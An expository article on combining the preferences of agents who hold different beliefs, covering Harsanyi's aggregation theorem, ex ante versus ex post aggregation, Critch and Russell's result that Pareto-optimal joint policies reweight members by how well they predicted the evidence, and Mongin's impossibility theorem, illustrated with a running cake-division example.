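# Combining the preferences of agents with different beliefs: how utility weights change under Bayesian updating

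## What does it mean to combine agents who disagree about facts as well as values?

Preference aggregation is the problem of combining group members' rankings of options into one ranking for the group. Economists and philosophers have mostly studied it for people who want different things, but it becomes harder when those people also believe different things. For example, three siblings who own a house together may disagree about how soon they need the money and about where prices are heading, but they must still agree on one set of instructions for their estate agent.

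Such instructions amount to a *joint policy*, a plan the members fix in advance for what someone will do on their behalf after each possible sequence of evidence. How much each member counts depends on a weight, the number that multiplies that member's interests before they are all added together. Members who share the same beliefs can set the weights once and keep them. If their beliefs differ, and no other plan looks better to all of them, the plan gives more weight, as evidence comes in, to the members who predicted that evidence better.

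A small case shows most of the difficulty. Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake that neither has seen, which will be either red or green. Alice thinks red is 90% likely, while Bob thinks green is 90% likely. They can split the cake or give all of it to one of them. Neither cares about the colour, and each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30.

### Utility, belief and evidence

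Those values are *utilities*, which have a definite meaning in terms of choice. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) build such a scale by fixing its two ends, then asking what gamble between them a person would accept in exchange for something in the middle. On Alice's scale, half a cake is two thirds of the way up, so she is indifferent between half a cake for certain and a two-in-three chance of a whole one.

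The *expected utility* of an uncertain prospect is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. For Alice, the prospect "the whole cake if it is red, nothing if it is green" has an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, which is more than the utility of half a cake for certain. Bob wants cake exactly as much as she does, but he gives red a probability of only 0.1, so his expected utility is 0.1 × 30 = 3.

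John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions ranks those gambles by expected utility, on some scale. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so Alice's utilities of 0, 20 and 30 could equally be 100, 120 and 130.

Their theory takes the probabilities as given, as at a roulette table, where everyone uses the same ones. A cake of unknown colour is more like a horse race, where bettors form their own probabilities and will usually differ. Leonard Savage dealt with this case in 1954. He showed that if a person's preferences between uncertain prospects satisfy seven axioms, those preferences reveal both a utility function and a single probability distribution over the possible states of the world, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*.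 Economists call this subjective expected utility.

Beliefs also change. A *prior* probability is what someone assigns before seeing a piece of evidence, a *posterior* what they assign afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(red given the evidence) = P(red) × P(the evidence given red) ÷ P(the evidence)

Suppose a friend with poor eyesight peeks into the box. Alice and Bob agree that she names the right colour 80% of the time, whichever colour it is. She says "red", and Alice and Bob both update correctly but still disagree. Before hearing her, Alice gave probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the cake being red and the friend saying "red", and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the cake being green and the friend saying "red". The total probability of hearing "red" was therefore 0.74, and Alice's posterior for a red cake is 0.72 ÷ 0.74, or about 97%. For Bob, the two products are 0.08 and 0.18, which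 total 0.26, so his posterior is 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31%.

The totals, 0.74 and 0.26, matter more in what follows than the posteriors. Each is the member's *likelihood* for the evidence, meaning the probability the member assigned to the report before hearing it. (Statisticians more often use the word for the 0.8, the probability of the report if the cake is red.) Alice assigned the report nearly three times the probability that Bob did.

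### Better for everyone, before and after

An option is *Pareto optimal* when no alternative is better for one member without being worse for another, with each member judging for themselves. The related Pareto principle requires a group to follow its members whenever they are unanimous. Neither idea specifies when the members should judge. They can judge *ex ante*, before the uncertainty resolves, in which case their judgements depend on their beliefs, or *ex post*, when only the outcomes are left to compare.

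Suppose Alice and Bob can bet on the color of a cake, with Alice taking all of it if it is red and Bob taking all of it if it is green. Each is 90% sure of winning, so each expects 27 from the bet, compared with 20 from an even split. Ex ante, the split is not Pareto optimal, because both would rather bet. If the box is opened and the cake is red, the bet gives Alice 30 and Bob nothing, while the split gives each of them 20, so neither division is better for both. Ex post, the split is as Pareto optimal as any other way of dividing the cake.

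If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, they would not both accept such a bet. For example, if both thought red was 90% likely, Bob would value his side at 3 and refuse.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The standard account of how to combine preferences under uncertainty comes from the economist John Harsanyi. The aggregation theorem of Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, concerns lotteries, meaning prospects whose probabilities are part of their description and therefore the same for everyone. In the version that Mongin and Pivato give, it has three premises:

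- Each member's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- The group respects unanimity. If all members are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group; if at least one member prefers the first and none prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

Now pick any utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ that represent the members' preferences in expected-utility form, and any such function W for the group. Then there are positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

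W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

The group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant b, which doesn't affect any choice. If we require only that the group be indifferent whenever every member is, the same formula follows, but some of the weights can be negative. Harsanyi noted in 1955 that ruling out negative weights takes one more postulate.

This strong result follows from modest assumptions, and none of them is that a group should add anything up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where the addition comes from with an example about fruit, applied here to Alice and Bob. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each one's utility runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. An apple has utility *a* for Alice, and a strawberry has utility *s* for Bob. The group's utility runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas.

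Suppose a fair coin decides which fruit Alice and Bob get. Under the first arrangement, Alice gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry if the coin lands heads, and both get coconuts if it lands tails. Under the second, Alice gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut on heads, while Alice gets a coconut and Bob gets a strawberry on tails. Each has an even chance of getting the fruit they like under either arrangement, so both are indifferent between the two, and the group must be indifferent too. Since the group also multiplies utilities by one half, its utility for the apple and strawberry together has to equal its utility for the apple alone plus its utility for the strawberry alone.

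Alice regards an apple as equivalent to a chance *a* of a banana. If Bob has a coconut either way, he doesn't mind which she gets, so by unanimity the group must also treat them as equivalent. The apple therefore contributes *a* × *w*, where *w* is the group's utility for Alice having a banana and Bob a coconut. By the same reasoning, the strawberry contributes *s* × *v*, where *v* is the group's utility for the reverse. The total is the weighted sum *aw* + *sv*.

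### Why the weights stay open

The theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine their size, partly because the size of a weight depends on the scale used for that member's utilities. If Alice's utilities are all multiplied by ten, dividing her weight by ten gives exactly the same group ranking. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that one can always build the weights into the members' scales, which turns the formula into an unweighted sum. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until the scales are fixed.

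Putting everyone's utilities on the same scale would not settle the weights. Suppose Alice and Bob share the same 0–20–30 scale and both know that the cake is red. With equal weights, splitting the cake scores 40 and giving it all to either of them scores 30. If Alice's weight is more than twice Bob's, giving her the whole cake scores highest. Both rankings satisfy every premise of the theorem, because Alice and Bob disagree about who should have the cake and the Pareto principle applies only where they agree. Harsanyi accepted that other considerations could influence the relative weights. He thought further postulates could exclude this only to the extent that comparisons of utility between people have an objective basis.

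There is a long-running dispute about whether the sum has anything to do with utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent a person's choices between gambles, and that the axioms don't make these utilities a measure of well-being. This objection matters less for a group that wants a Pareto optimal plan than for moral theory, because Pareto optimality depends only on the members' rankings of prospects. It matters more once someone claims that a particular set of weights is fair.

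### Where the agreed probabilities enter

The fruit argument relies on both members being indifferent between the two arrangements to get the equation that produced the sum, and this step fails when beliefs differ. If the colour of the cake replaces the coin, with red for heads and green for tails, Alice is still indifferent, since she gets her apple on red under both arrangements. But Bob prefers the second arrangement, because it gives him his strawberry on green, which he thinks is 90% likely, while the first gives it to him on red, which he thinks is 10% likely.

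The same point shows up in the algebra. Let *p* be a shared probability distribution over states of the world *s*, let uᵢ(*s*) be the utility that member *i* gets in state *s* under some plan, and let wᵢ be that member's weight. Then

Σᵢ wᵢ Σₛ p(s) uᵢ(s) = Σₛ p(s) Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(s)

A group can add up its members' expected utilities, or it can add up their utilities within each state and then take the expectation. Both procedures give the same result when the members share the same beliefs. But if each member has their own distribution pᵢ, the probabilities no longer factor out of the sum over members. The two procedures can then give different results, so the group has to choose one.

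### Two modes of aggregation

In *ex ante aggregation*, each member evaluates a plan with their own probabilities and utilities, and the group ranks plans by the weighted sum of these evaluations. With equal weights, the bet on the cake scores 27 + 27 = 54 and the split scores 40, so the group chooses the bet.

*Ex post aggregation* follows the right-hand side. The group first forms its own probability distribution, perhaps by averaging those of its members, and separately forms its own utility function. It then uses the two to calculate an expectation. Averaging 90% and 10% gives the group a probability of 50% for red. With equal weights, the bet yields a total utility of 30 whether the cake is red or green, so it scores 30 whatever probability the group gives to red. The split still scores 40, so the group splits the cake.

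So ex post aggregation can overrule a preference that every member shares, whereas ex ante aggregation with positive weights cannot, because a sum rises when all its terms rise. But ex ante aggregation does not give the group beliefs of its own. The 54 was calculated with no group probability for red, and a group that ranks plans this way generally will not look like one person with one set of beliefs and aims. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, writes that the combination is "perfectly possible" when beliefs are identical, but that when they differ, no expected-utility preference for the group satisfies the Pareto principle. Philippe Mongin proved this impossibility in 1995.

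Ex post aggregation has a less obvious weakness. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, found that the group's choice can depend on how finely it describes its options. In the cake example, suppose the group's list of outcomes leaves out colour and has "settle it by the bet" as a single entry. Alice and Bob each attach a utility of 27 to that entry, so it totals 54 and beats the split. If the description includes colour, the same bet scores 30 and loses to the split, even though neither of them has changed their mind. Hild and colleagues showed that such reversals may continue as the group adds more detail.

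Mongin and Pivato conclude from this that there is no genuine ex post alternative to the ex ante principle. That may go too far, because a group that could agree on a list of outcomes detailed enough to cover everything that mattered to anyone would have nothing left to refine. But few real decisions come with such a list, so the argument is still a reason to take the ex ante mode seriously, despite the odd sort of group it produces.

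The ex ante mode, however, has its own difficulty once the agents learn more. Alice and Bob gave themselves equal weights and chose the bet. They then open the box, see that the cake is red, and now agree on all the facts. If they apply equal weights again, splitting the cake scores 40 and giving it all to Alice scores 30. But under the plan they both preferred an hour ago, Alice gets the whole cake. For the weighted scores to favor carrying out that plan, they would now have to use different weights.

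## Why must the weights change when evidence arrives?

Alice and Bob will carry out their bet if, for example, Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1, the probabilities they each gave to a red cake before anyone opened the box. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) give a short proof of the general rule for any finite series of observations and decisions. After each piece of evidence, a Pareto optimal joint policy must weigh each member's interests by that member's starting weight times the probability the member had given to the evidence. Economists already knew a version of this rule from the theory of risk-sharing.

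### Two parties and one machine

Critch considers two parties who could build or buy one machine to act for both of them. They might be a couple with a household robot, or two countries deciding whether to share a powerful AI system. If they can't agree on what the machine should do, each will probably get its own. Critch fears that between countries this could lead to an arms race that leaves neither side enough time to make its system safe. So he wanted to know how a shared machine would have to act so that no alternative was preferred by both parties. The argument doesn't require a machine, and Critch and Russell note that a corporation could also act for the two parties.

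Time runs in a fixed number of steps. At each step the machine receives an observation and takes an action, which may change the state of the world. The joint policy can depend on the whole history of observations and actions, and it may tell the machine to randomise. The members must have the same list of possible observations and the same list of possible actions, since otherwise they could not discuss the same set of instructions. They can disagree about everything else: which hidden states the world can be in, how likely each one is, how actions change them, and what the machine will observe as a result. Each member also has a utility function over the whole course of events. (Computer scientists call one member's complete view of such a problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.)

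E₁[U₁; π] is the utility that Alice expects from policy π under her own beliefs, and E₂[U₂; π] is the utility that Bob expects from it under his.

### From policies to a weighted sum

Suppose the members can have the machine draw a random number at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. If both members agree that it will follow the first with probability *q*, each one's expected utility is *q* times their expected utility from the first policy plus 1 − *q* times their expected utility from the second. Plot each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. By randomising, the members can reach any point on the line segment between two policies' points, so the set of reachable points is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes.

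The cake example has nine policies without randomisation, because the machine can divide the cake in three ways for each of two colours. The bet gives the point (27, 27), and the even split gives (20, 20). The bet is better for both members than four of the other policies, including the even split. The remaining five, including the bet, are the outer corners of the set.

Through any Pareto optimal point of a convex set one can draw a straight line that has the whole set on one side of it. All points on such a line have the same value of w₁*x* + w₂*y*, for some numbers w₁ and w₂ that are not negative, and no point in the set has a higher value. So for every Pareto optimal policy there are weights such that the policy maximises

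w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π]

These are the starting weights, which we can scale to sum to one. The formula is the same as in ex ante aggregation, but here we did not assume it. Members who can randomise and want a Pareto optimal policy will end up with one of this form, even if they never discuss weights.

The reverse also holds as long as both weights are positive. If some other policy were better for Alice and no worse for Bob, its weighted sum would be higher, so a policy that maximises the sum has no such rival. Comparing the five corner policies gives the range of starting weights that selects each one:

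| Joint policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Alice's starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the whole cake, whatever its colour | 30 | 0 | above 18/19 |
| Alice gets it all if red; they split it if green | 29 | 18 | 9/11 to 18/19 |
| The bet | 27 | 27 | 2/11 to 9/11 |
| They split it if red; Bob gets it all if green | 18 | 29 | 1/19 to 2/11 |
| Bob gets the whole cake, whatever its colour | 0 | 30 | below 1/19 |

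### What evidence does to the weights

Take the simplest case, in which the machine makes one observation *o* and then takes one action. What Alice expects overall is an average, over the possible observations, of what she would expect after each one. If P₁(*o*) is the probability she gives to observation *o*, and P₂(*o*) is Bob's, the weighted sum becomes

Σₒ ( w₁P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o; π] + w₂P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o; π] )

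There is one bracket for each observation. The instruction for a red cake affects only the "red" bracket, and the instruction for a green cake affects only the "green" one. The total is therefore as large as it can be when each bracket is as large as it can be, and we can choose the instructions one at a time. After observing *o*, the machine should take the action *a* that maximises

w₁P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a]

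The starting weight w₁ has become w₁P₁(*o*). Dividing both new weights by their sum gives the current weights and doesn't change which action is best.

When a person decides alone, the probability they assigned to the evidence multiplies the value of every option equally, so it cancels and they can ignore it after updating. When Alice and Bob decide together, each has assigned the evidence a probability. If the two probabilities differ, they can't both cancel, and their ratio changes the relative weights of Alice and Bob.

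For a longer series of steps, the same argument runs backwards from the last decision. In the theorem, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there is a single pair of starting weights such that, at every step *i* and after every history hᵢ, the machine's choice maximises

w₁P₁(o₁…oᵢ | do(a₁…aᵢ₋₁)) · E₁[U₁ | hᵢ, a] + w₂P₂(o₁…oᵢ | do(a₁…aᵢ₋₁)) · E₂[U₂ | hᵢ, a]

on the understanding that it will choose in the same way at later steps. (The word "do" needs some explanation, which follows shortly, and the "if" needs a small repair when one of the weights is zero.) Two rules follow from the formula. The machine must judge each member's interests by that member's own beliefs, updated on the evidence, and it must scale each member's weight by how probable that member had considered the evidence so far.

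The report of "red" from the friend with poor eyesight had a likelihood of 0.74 for Alice and 0.26 for Bob. The starting weights were equal, so these likelihoods are now the weights. If the machine has to divide the cake at this point, giving it all to Alice scores 0.74 × 30 = 22.2 and splitting it scores 20. Alice therefore gets the whole cake, while Bob still thinks it is probably green.

Suppose instead that the machine opens the box first, and the cake is green. Alice had given a probability of 0.02 to the friend saying "red" and the cake being green, and Bob had given it 0.18. The current weights are therefore 0.1 for Alice and 0.9 for Bob. The friend's report doesn't affect these weights once the colour is known, because Alice and Bob agreed about how reliable she was.

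Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Critch, summarises the theorem as favouring the preferences of whoever had the more accurate beliefs. This is fair if "accurate" means having given a higher probability to what happened. A red cake would shift weight to Alice even if her 90% for red were a hunch and Bob's 90% for green rested on years of studying cakes.

### Why the machine's own actions don't count

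The notation P(*o* | do(*a*)) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It stands for the probability of observing *o* if someone simply sets the actions to *a*, without treating the choice of *a* as a clue to anything. Critch describes it as the probability of *o* under a policy that goes through the actions *a* no matter what it observes. Summed over the hidden states *s*, it is

P(o₁…oₙ | do(a₁…aₙ)) = Σₛ P(s₁) · Πᵢ P(oᵢ | sᵢ) · P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

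The full probability of a history would contain one more factor at each step, the probability that the policy selects action aᵢ. Alice and Bob both know the policy, so this factor is the same for both and does not affect their relative weights.

The machine's actions still matter because they affect what the members expect it to observe. Suppose the machine can look at the cake under a white lamp or a red one. Under the white lamp, Alice gives a probability of 0.9 to the cake looking red, and Bob gives 0.1. Under the red lamp every cake looks red, so both members give that observation a probability of one and the weights don't change. The decision to use the red lamp is not evidence about the cake either. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a paper on a similar error in sequence models, gives the general principle that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions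 themselves. A machine that ignored this principle might favour Alice once, treat its own choice as evidence that she had been right, and then favour her even more.

### One decision-maker and two possible worlds

Critch and Russell prove the theorem with a different picture, which is useful in its own right. Imagine a single decision-maker who believes that someone tossed a weighted coin before anything else happened. With probability w₁ the coin chose Alice, in which case the world works as Alice believes and the goal is to maximise Alice's utility. With probability w₂ it chose Bob, and then the world works as Bob believes and the goal is to maximise Bob's utility. The decision-maker never sees the coin. The expected utility of a policy π is then

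w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π]

This is the sum that a Pareto optimal policy maximises, so finding such a policy for two people is the same problem as finding the best policy for this one imaginary person. As evidence comes in, the imaginary person updates by Bayes' rule on which way the coin fell:

P(coin chose member j | o, do(a)) ∝ wⱼPⱼ(o | do(a))

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and the right-hand side is member *j*'s current weight before rescaling. Current weights therefore behave just like the posterior probabilities of two competing hypotheses, so results about posteriors apply to them directly.

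The formulas for this mixture in both 2017 papers appear to contain two slips. The expected utility has E₂ next to U₁ where it should have E₁. The formulas also multiply the probability of every observation by the probability of the coin's result. The coin's probability should enter only once, at the start, and after that the observation probabilities in Alice's world are Alice's own: P(*o* | coin chose Alice, *s*) = P₁(*o* | *s*). With the extra factor, the probabilities of all possible observations in her world would add up to w₁ instead of one. The theorem still holds despite both slips, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives a version of the mixture without them.

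Desai and colleagues also used the mixture to run a small simulation, in which a robot moves around a grid with two goal squares. One member, an optimist, wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always succeed. The other, a sceptic, wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one move in five fails. In a run where every move succeeded, the robot set off towards goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. Each success multiplies the sceptic's weight, relative to the optimist's, by 0.8, so eight of them cut it to about a sixth. In a world where moves could fail, the robot's first move failed. The optimist had considered that impossible, so the optimist's weight fell to zero at once. The simulation is too simple to reveal much about real disputes, but it shows that standard planning software for one decision-maker can compute a policy for two.

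The coin, which Critch calls a fiction, is odd because it ties facts to values. Neither Alice nor Bob thinks that a red cake would make Alice's enjoyment more important, but the imaginary decision-maker treats the colour as evidence about whose utility to pursue. Critch speculates that a person whose mind worked roughly like such a mixture might experience a shift of weights as finding the answer to a moral question. He offers no evidence for this, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

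### When beliefs agree

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability. P₁ and P₂ are then a common factor, which drops out, and the machine maximises

w₁E[U₁ | h, a] + w₂E[U₂ | h, a] = E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ | h, a]

with weights that never change. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum, which Critch and Russell obtain as a corollary of their theorem.

Constant weights are not enough to recover Harsanyi's formula. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree only about something that the machine will never observe. They then always assign equal likelihoods to what it does observe, so the weights never change. But E₁ and E₂ remain different, whereas Harsanyi's formula uses a single expectation.

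### Why no fixed weights reproduce the bet

Critch and Russell show that no fixed weight leads the machine to carry out the bet. Let *r* be Alice's fixed weight and 1 − *r* Bob's. Once the machine has seen the cake, the score of each option does not depend on the cake's colour. Giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*).

If *r* is above 2/3, Alice always gets the cake, and if *r* is below 1/3, Bob always gets it. In either case, the other person expects nothing. Between these values, the machine always splits the cake, and each expects 20.

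That leaves the two boundary values, where a designer might try to imitate the bet by having the machine use the colour to break ties. At *r* = 2/3, giving Alice the whole cake and splitting it both score 20, so the colour could decide between them. But Bob never gets more than half the cake, so he can't expect more than 20. At *r* = 1/3, the same is true of Alice. So with any fixed weight, at least one of them expects 20 or less, whereas both would expect 27 from the bet.

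Tossing a fair coin for the cake would not help either, since each would then expect only 15. Letting the colour decide works better because each believes they are more likely than not to win.

A machine with fixed equal weights has the same problem that Alice and Bob had when they applied equal weights a second time after opening the box. It plans to carry out the bet, but once it finds a red cake, giving the cake to Alice scores 0.5 × 30 = 15 and splitting it scores 20, so it splits the cake, even though its plan already covered this case. If Alice and Bob can see this in advance, they know they have commissioned a machine that always splits the cake, which each of them values at 20.

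With updated weights, the plan is still the best choice. On red, giving the cake to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. On green, the weights are reversed, so Bob gets the cake.

Any weight above 2/3 would have given Alice the red cake, so this example doesn't show why her weight should be exactly 0.9. The exact weight matters if the machine can cut the cake anywhere and each member's utility is the logarithm of their share. The weighted sum is then highest when each member's share equals their current weight. If the members start with equal weights, Alice should get 90% of a red cake and 10% of a green one. If the machine instead gave her a weight of 0.7 for a red cake and 0.3 for a green one, she would get 70% of the red cake or 30% of the green one, and both members would expect less utility.

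### How much disagreement it takes

Alice and Bob bet only if they disagree strongly enough. Suppose each assigns probability *p* to their own colour. The bet is worth 30*p* to each of them and the split is worth 20, so with equal starting weights the machine carries out the bet only if *p* is above 2/3. At *p* = 0.6 the bet is worth 18, and they are better off splitting the cake. The threshold is 2/3 because half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one. It would fall to just over 1/2 if they valued half a cake at just over 15, and rise to 29/30 if they valued it at 29.

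The weights shift whether or not there is a bet. At *p* = 0.6, if the cake is red, they move from 0.5 each to 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, which isn't enough to change what the machine does.

### Why both members agree to it

Alice and Bob can each accept a plan under which they could lose most of their influence because neither expects to lose it. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that her weight will rise to 0.9 and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.1, so her expected weight is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Bob makes the same calculation with the colours reversed and also expects 0.82. The weights they expect add up to 1.64, even though their actual weights will add up to one.

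A general result in Hart and Rinott's *Posterior Probabilities* (2020) explains this. An observer who knows that a hypothesis is true expects evidence to raise someone else's probability for it on average, unless the evidence has no bearing on it. In the picture with the coin, Alice judges the policy as if she knew that the coin had chosen her world. She therefore expects the imaginary decision-maker's probability for her world, which is her weight, to rise.

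To prove this, let *q* be Alice's weight after the evidence arrives. The imaginary decision-maker expects *q* to equal w₁ on average, because Bayesians expect their future beliefs to match their current ones on average. By Bayes' rule, Alice considers evidence that would lead to a weight of *q* to be *q*/w₁ times as likely as the decision-maker does. The average weight she expects is therefore the decision-maker's average of *q*², divided by w₁. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so this is at least w₁²/w₁ = w₁. In the cake example, the decision-maker considers *q* equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, so the average of *q*² is 0.41 and Alice expects an average weight of 0.41 ÷ 0.5 = 0.82.

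However, an agent can expect updating to raise its weight but lower its utility. Suppose Alice and Bob are each 60% confident in their own colour and Alice has a starting weight of 0.6. If the weights stayed fixed, the machine would split the cake and each would expect 20 units of utility. With updating, a red cake raises Alice's weight to about 0.69 and she gets all of it, while a green cake makes the weights equal and they share it. Bob expects his weight to rise slightly, from 0.40 to about 0.42, but he expects only 12 units of utility instead of 20, while Alice expects 26.

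If a fixed-weight policy is not Pareto optimal, some policy with updated weights is better for one member and no worse for the other, but it may need different starting weights. So the theorem doesn't imply that each member gains when a group keeps its starting weights and begins to update them. Bob should care a great deal about the starting weights, which the members must settle by bargaining.

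### Conditions on the theorem

The theorem assumes a fixed last step, which is where the backward argument starts. Without one, the argument needs a substitute, such as discounting the future. With finitely many steps, observations and actions, there are also finitely many policies that don't randomise, so the set of expected utilities is a polygon.

Those straight edges matter when a member's weight is zero. Both papers allow a starting weight of zero, but they define Pareto optimality differently. Critch rules out a policy only if another policy is better for both members. Critch and Russell use a stricter definition, which also rules out a policy if another is better for one member and no worse for the other. Suppose Alice has all the weight and is certain that the cake is red. She expects 30 from always getting the cake and 30 from the bet, because she thinks a green cake is impossible.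 Both policies maximise the weighted sum, but Bob expects nothing if Alice always gets the cake and 27 from the bet. Always giving Alice the cake is therefore Pareto optimal by Critch's definition but not by the stricter one.

Requiring positive weights fixes this. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the set of possible utilities has only flat sides, as it does here, positive weights select all the Pareto optimal points and no others. If the set had a curved edge, positive weights might fail to select some Pareto optimal points.

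A more demanding assumption is that the members have common knowledge of each other's beliefs. This means that each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on, and they still disagree. If Bob suspected that Alice had already looked in the box, he ought to treat her confidence as evidence and might no longer want to bet. Critch calls the assumption critical, though he adds that it is enough for the members to have a lasting disagreement that the machine cannot resolve. Writing the beliefs down may also be hard in practice. In a report that the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) published alongside the later paper, a referee doubted that people would be able or willing to state their beliefs precisely enough.

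The same referee also doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer arrangement to an efficient but lopsided one. This seems right as an objection to particular starting weights. Critch points out that a policy of serving one member and ignoring the other can be Pareto optimal, but that two nations would be unlikely to agree to it.

It is less convincing as an objection to changing the weights, because members who care about fairness can include it in their utilities. If Alice and Bob each valued a whole cake at only 22, because the winner would feel bad about leaving the other with nothing, each would value the bet at 0.9 × 22 = 19.8 and prefer to split the cake. A machine with updated weights would then split it too, whatever the cake's colour.

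## Can such a group behave like a single Bayesian agent?

A Bayesian agent in the usual sense has one probability distribution and one utility function, and evidence changes only its probabilities. Economists have proved that a group whose members disagree about the facts cannot be an agent of this kind and also respect its members' unanimous preferences, unless it gives some of them no weight. Critch imagines a single decision-maker who never sees which way the coin fell and who could act like a group with shifting weights. She gets around the result only because the value she places on an outcome depends on the coin.

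### The impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied groups that form their beliefs and their values separately and then maximise expected utility. They assumed that

- the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values;
- when all members agree in their beliefs, the group's beliefs follow them;
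- the whole procedure always leads to a Pareto optimal choice.

The only procedures that satisfy all this are dictatorial about beliefs, which means that the group adopts one member's probabilities and disregards everyone else's.

It would be natural to blame the separation of beliefs from values, but Mongin's theorem of 1995 does without it. He worked in Savage's framework. In 1998 Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts and State-Dependent Utility Theory*, restated the problem in a framework due to Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, where the proof is shorter. There an *act* yields a lottery with known odds in each state of the world, so the framework has room for both the horse race and the roulette table. The theorem needs four assumptions:

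- Each member *i* ranks acts by subjective expected utility, with probabilities pᵢ over states and a utility function uᵢ over outcomes.
- The group does the same, with probabilities p₀ and a utility function u₀.
- If every member finds one act at least as good as another, so does the group.
- The members' tastes are diverse enough that, for each member, there are two lotteries between which that member has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

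Every member with a positive weight therefore has exactly the group's beliefs. If no two members have the same beliefs, only one can have a positive weight.

### The proof

Choosing between two acts by lottery mixes everyone's expected utilities in the same proportions, including the group's. The convexity argument that produced the starting weights therefore works here too. The group's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with weights aᵢ that are not negative, plus a constant. Now take two acts that differ only in state *s*, where one yields *x* and the other yields *y*. The other states cancel, which leaves

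p₀(s) [u₀(x) − u₀(y)] = Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ(s) [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)]

Let *x* be an even split of the cake, and let *y* be a lottery that gives the whole cake to Bob with probability 2/3 and to Alice with probability 1/3. Both are worth 20 to Bob, so his term drops out. Alice values the split at 20 and the lottery at 10. If we replace the lottery with the split on red only, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 10 × a₁ = 9a₁. If we replace it on green only, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 10 × a₁ = a₁. The group's own utilities don't depend on the colour, so the difference u₀(*x*) − u₀(*y*) is the same in both cases. The ratio of nine to one must therefore come from the group's probabilities, which means the group must think red is 90% likely.

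But we can also swap the roles, with a lottery that leaves Alice indifferent and Bob worse off. The same calculation then gives 1a₂ on red and 9a₂ on green, so the group must think red is 10% likely. It can't hold both beliefs, so a₁ or a₂ is zero.

In the general case, if *i* is the only member with a preference between lotteries *x* and *y*, summing the equation over all states gives u₀(*x*) − u₀(*y*) = aᵢ [uᵢ(*x*) − uᵢ(*y*)]. Substituting this into the equation for a single state *s* gives aᵢp₀(*s*) = aᵢpᵢ(*s*), so either member *i* has no weight or p₀ and pᵢ are the same.

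Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, point out that the result depends on how strong the unanimity condition is. Under the condition used above, such a group can still exist as a copy of one member. A stronger condition also requires the group to strictly prefer one act to another whenever at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference. Every member must then have a positive weight, and no such group exists if their beliefs differ.

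The diversity assumption also matters, because the problem arises when people who disagree about facts also want different things. Suppose Alice and Bob both wanted the cake to go to the same neighbour and disagreed only about its colour. Their utility functions would be identical, so the right-hand side of the equation would be a weighted average of their probabilities times their common utility. The group could then adopt the averaged probabilities as its belief.

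Even mild disagreement can lead a group with a single set of beliefs to overrule a preference that all its members share. Suppose Alice and Bob are each only 60% confident in their own colour, so that they would rather split the cake than bet on it, and the group weighs them equally. Now suppose a certain split is no longer available, and they have two options. They can bet the whole cake on its colour, which each values at 18, or accept a lottery that splits the cake with probability 1/5 and otherwise tosses a fair coin for it, which each values at 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 15 = 16. Both prefer the bet, but the group chooses the lottery because the utilities add up to 32 for the lottery and 30 for the bet, whatever the colour. This conflict would have gone unnoticed while the certain split was available, because Alice, Bob and the group all prefer it to both other options. The theorem is about a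 complete ranking of every conceivable act, and a group with few options may never face a pair on which it overrules its members.

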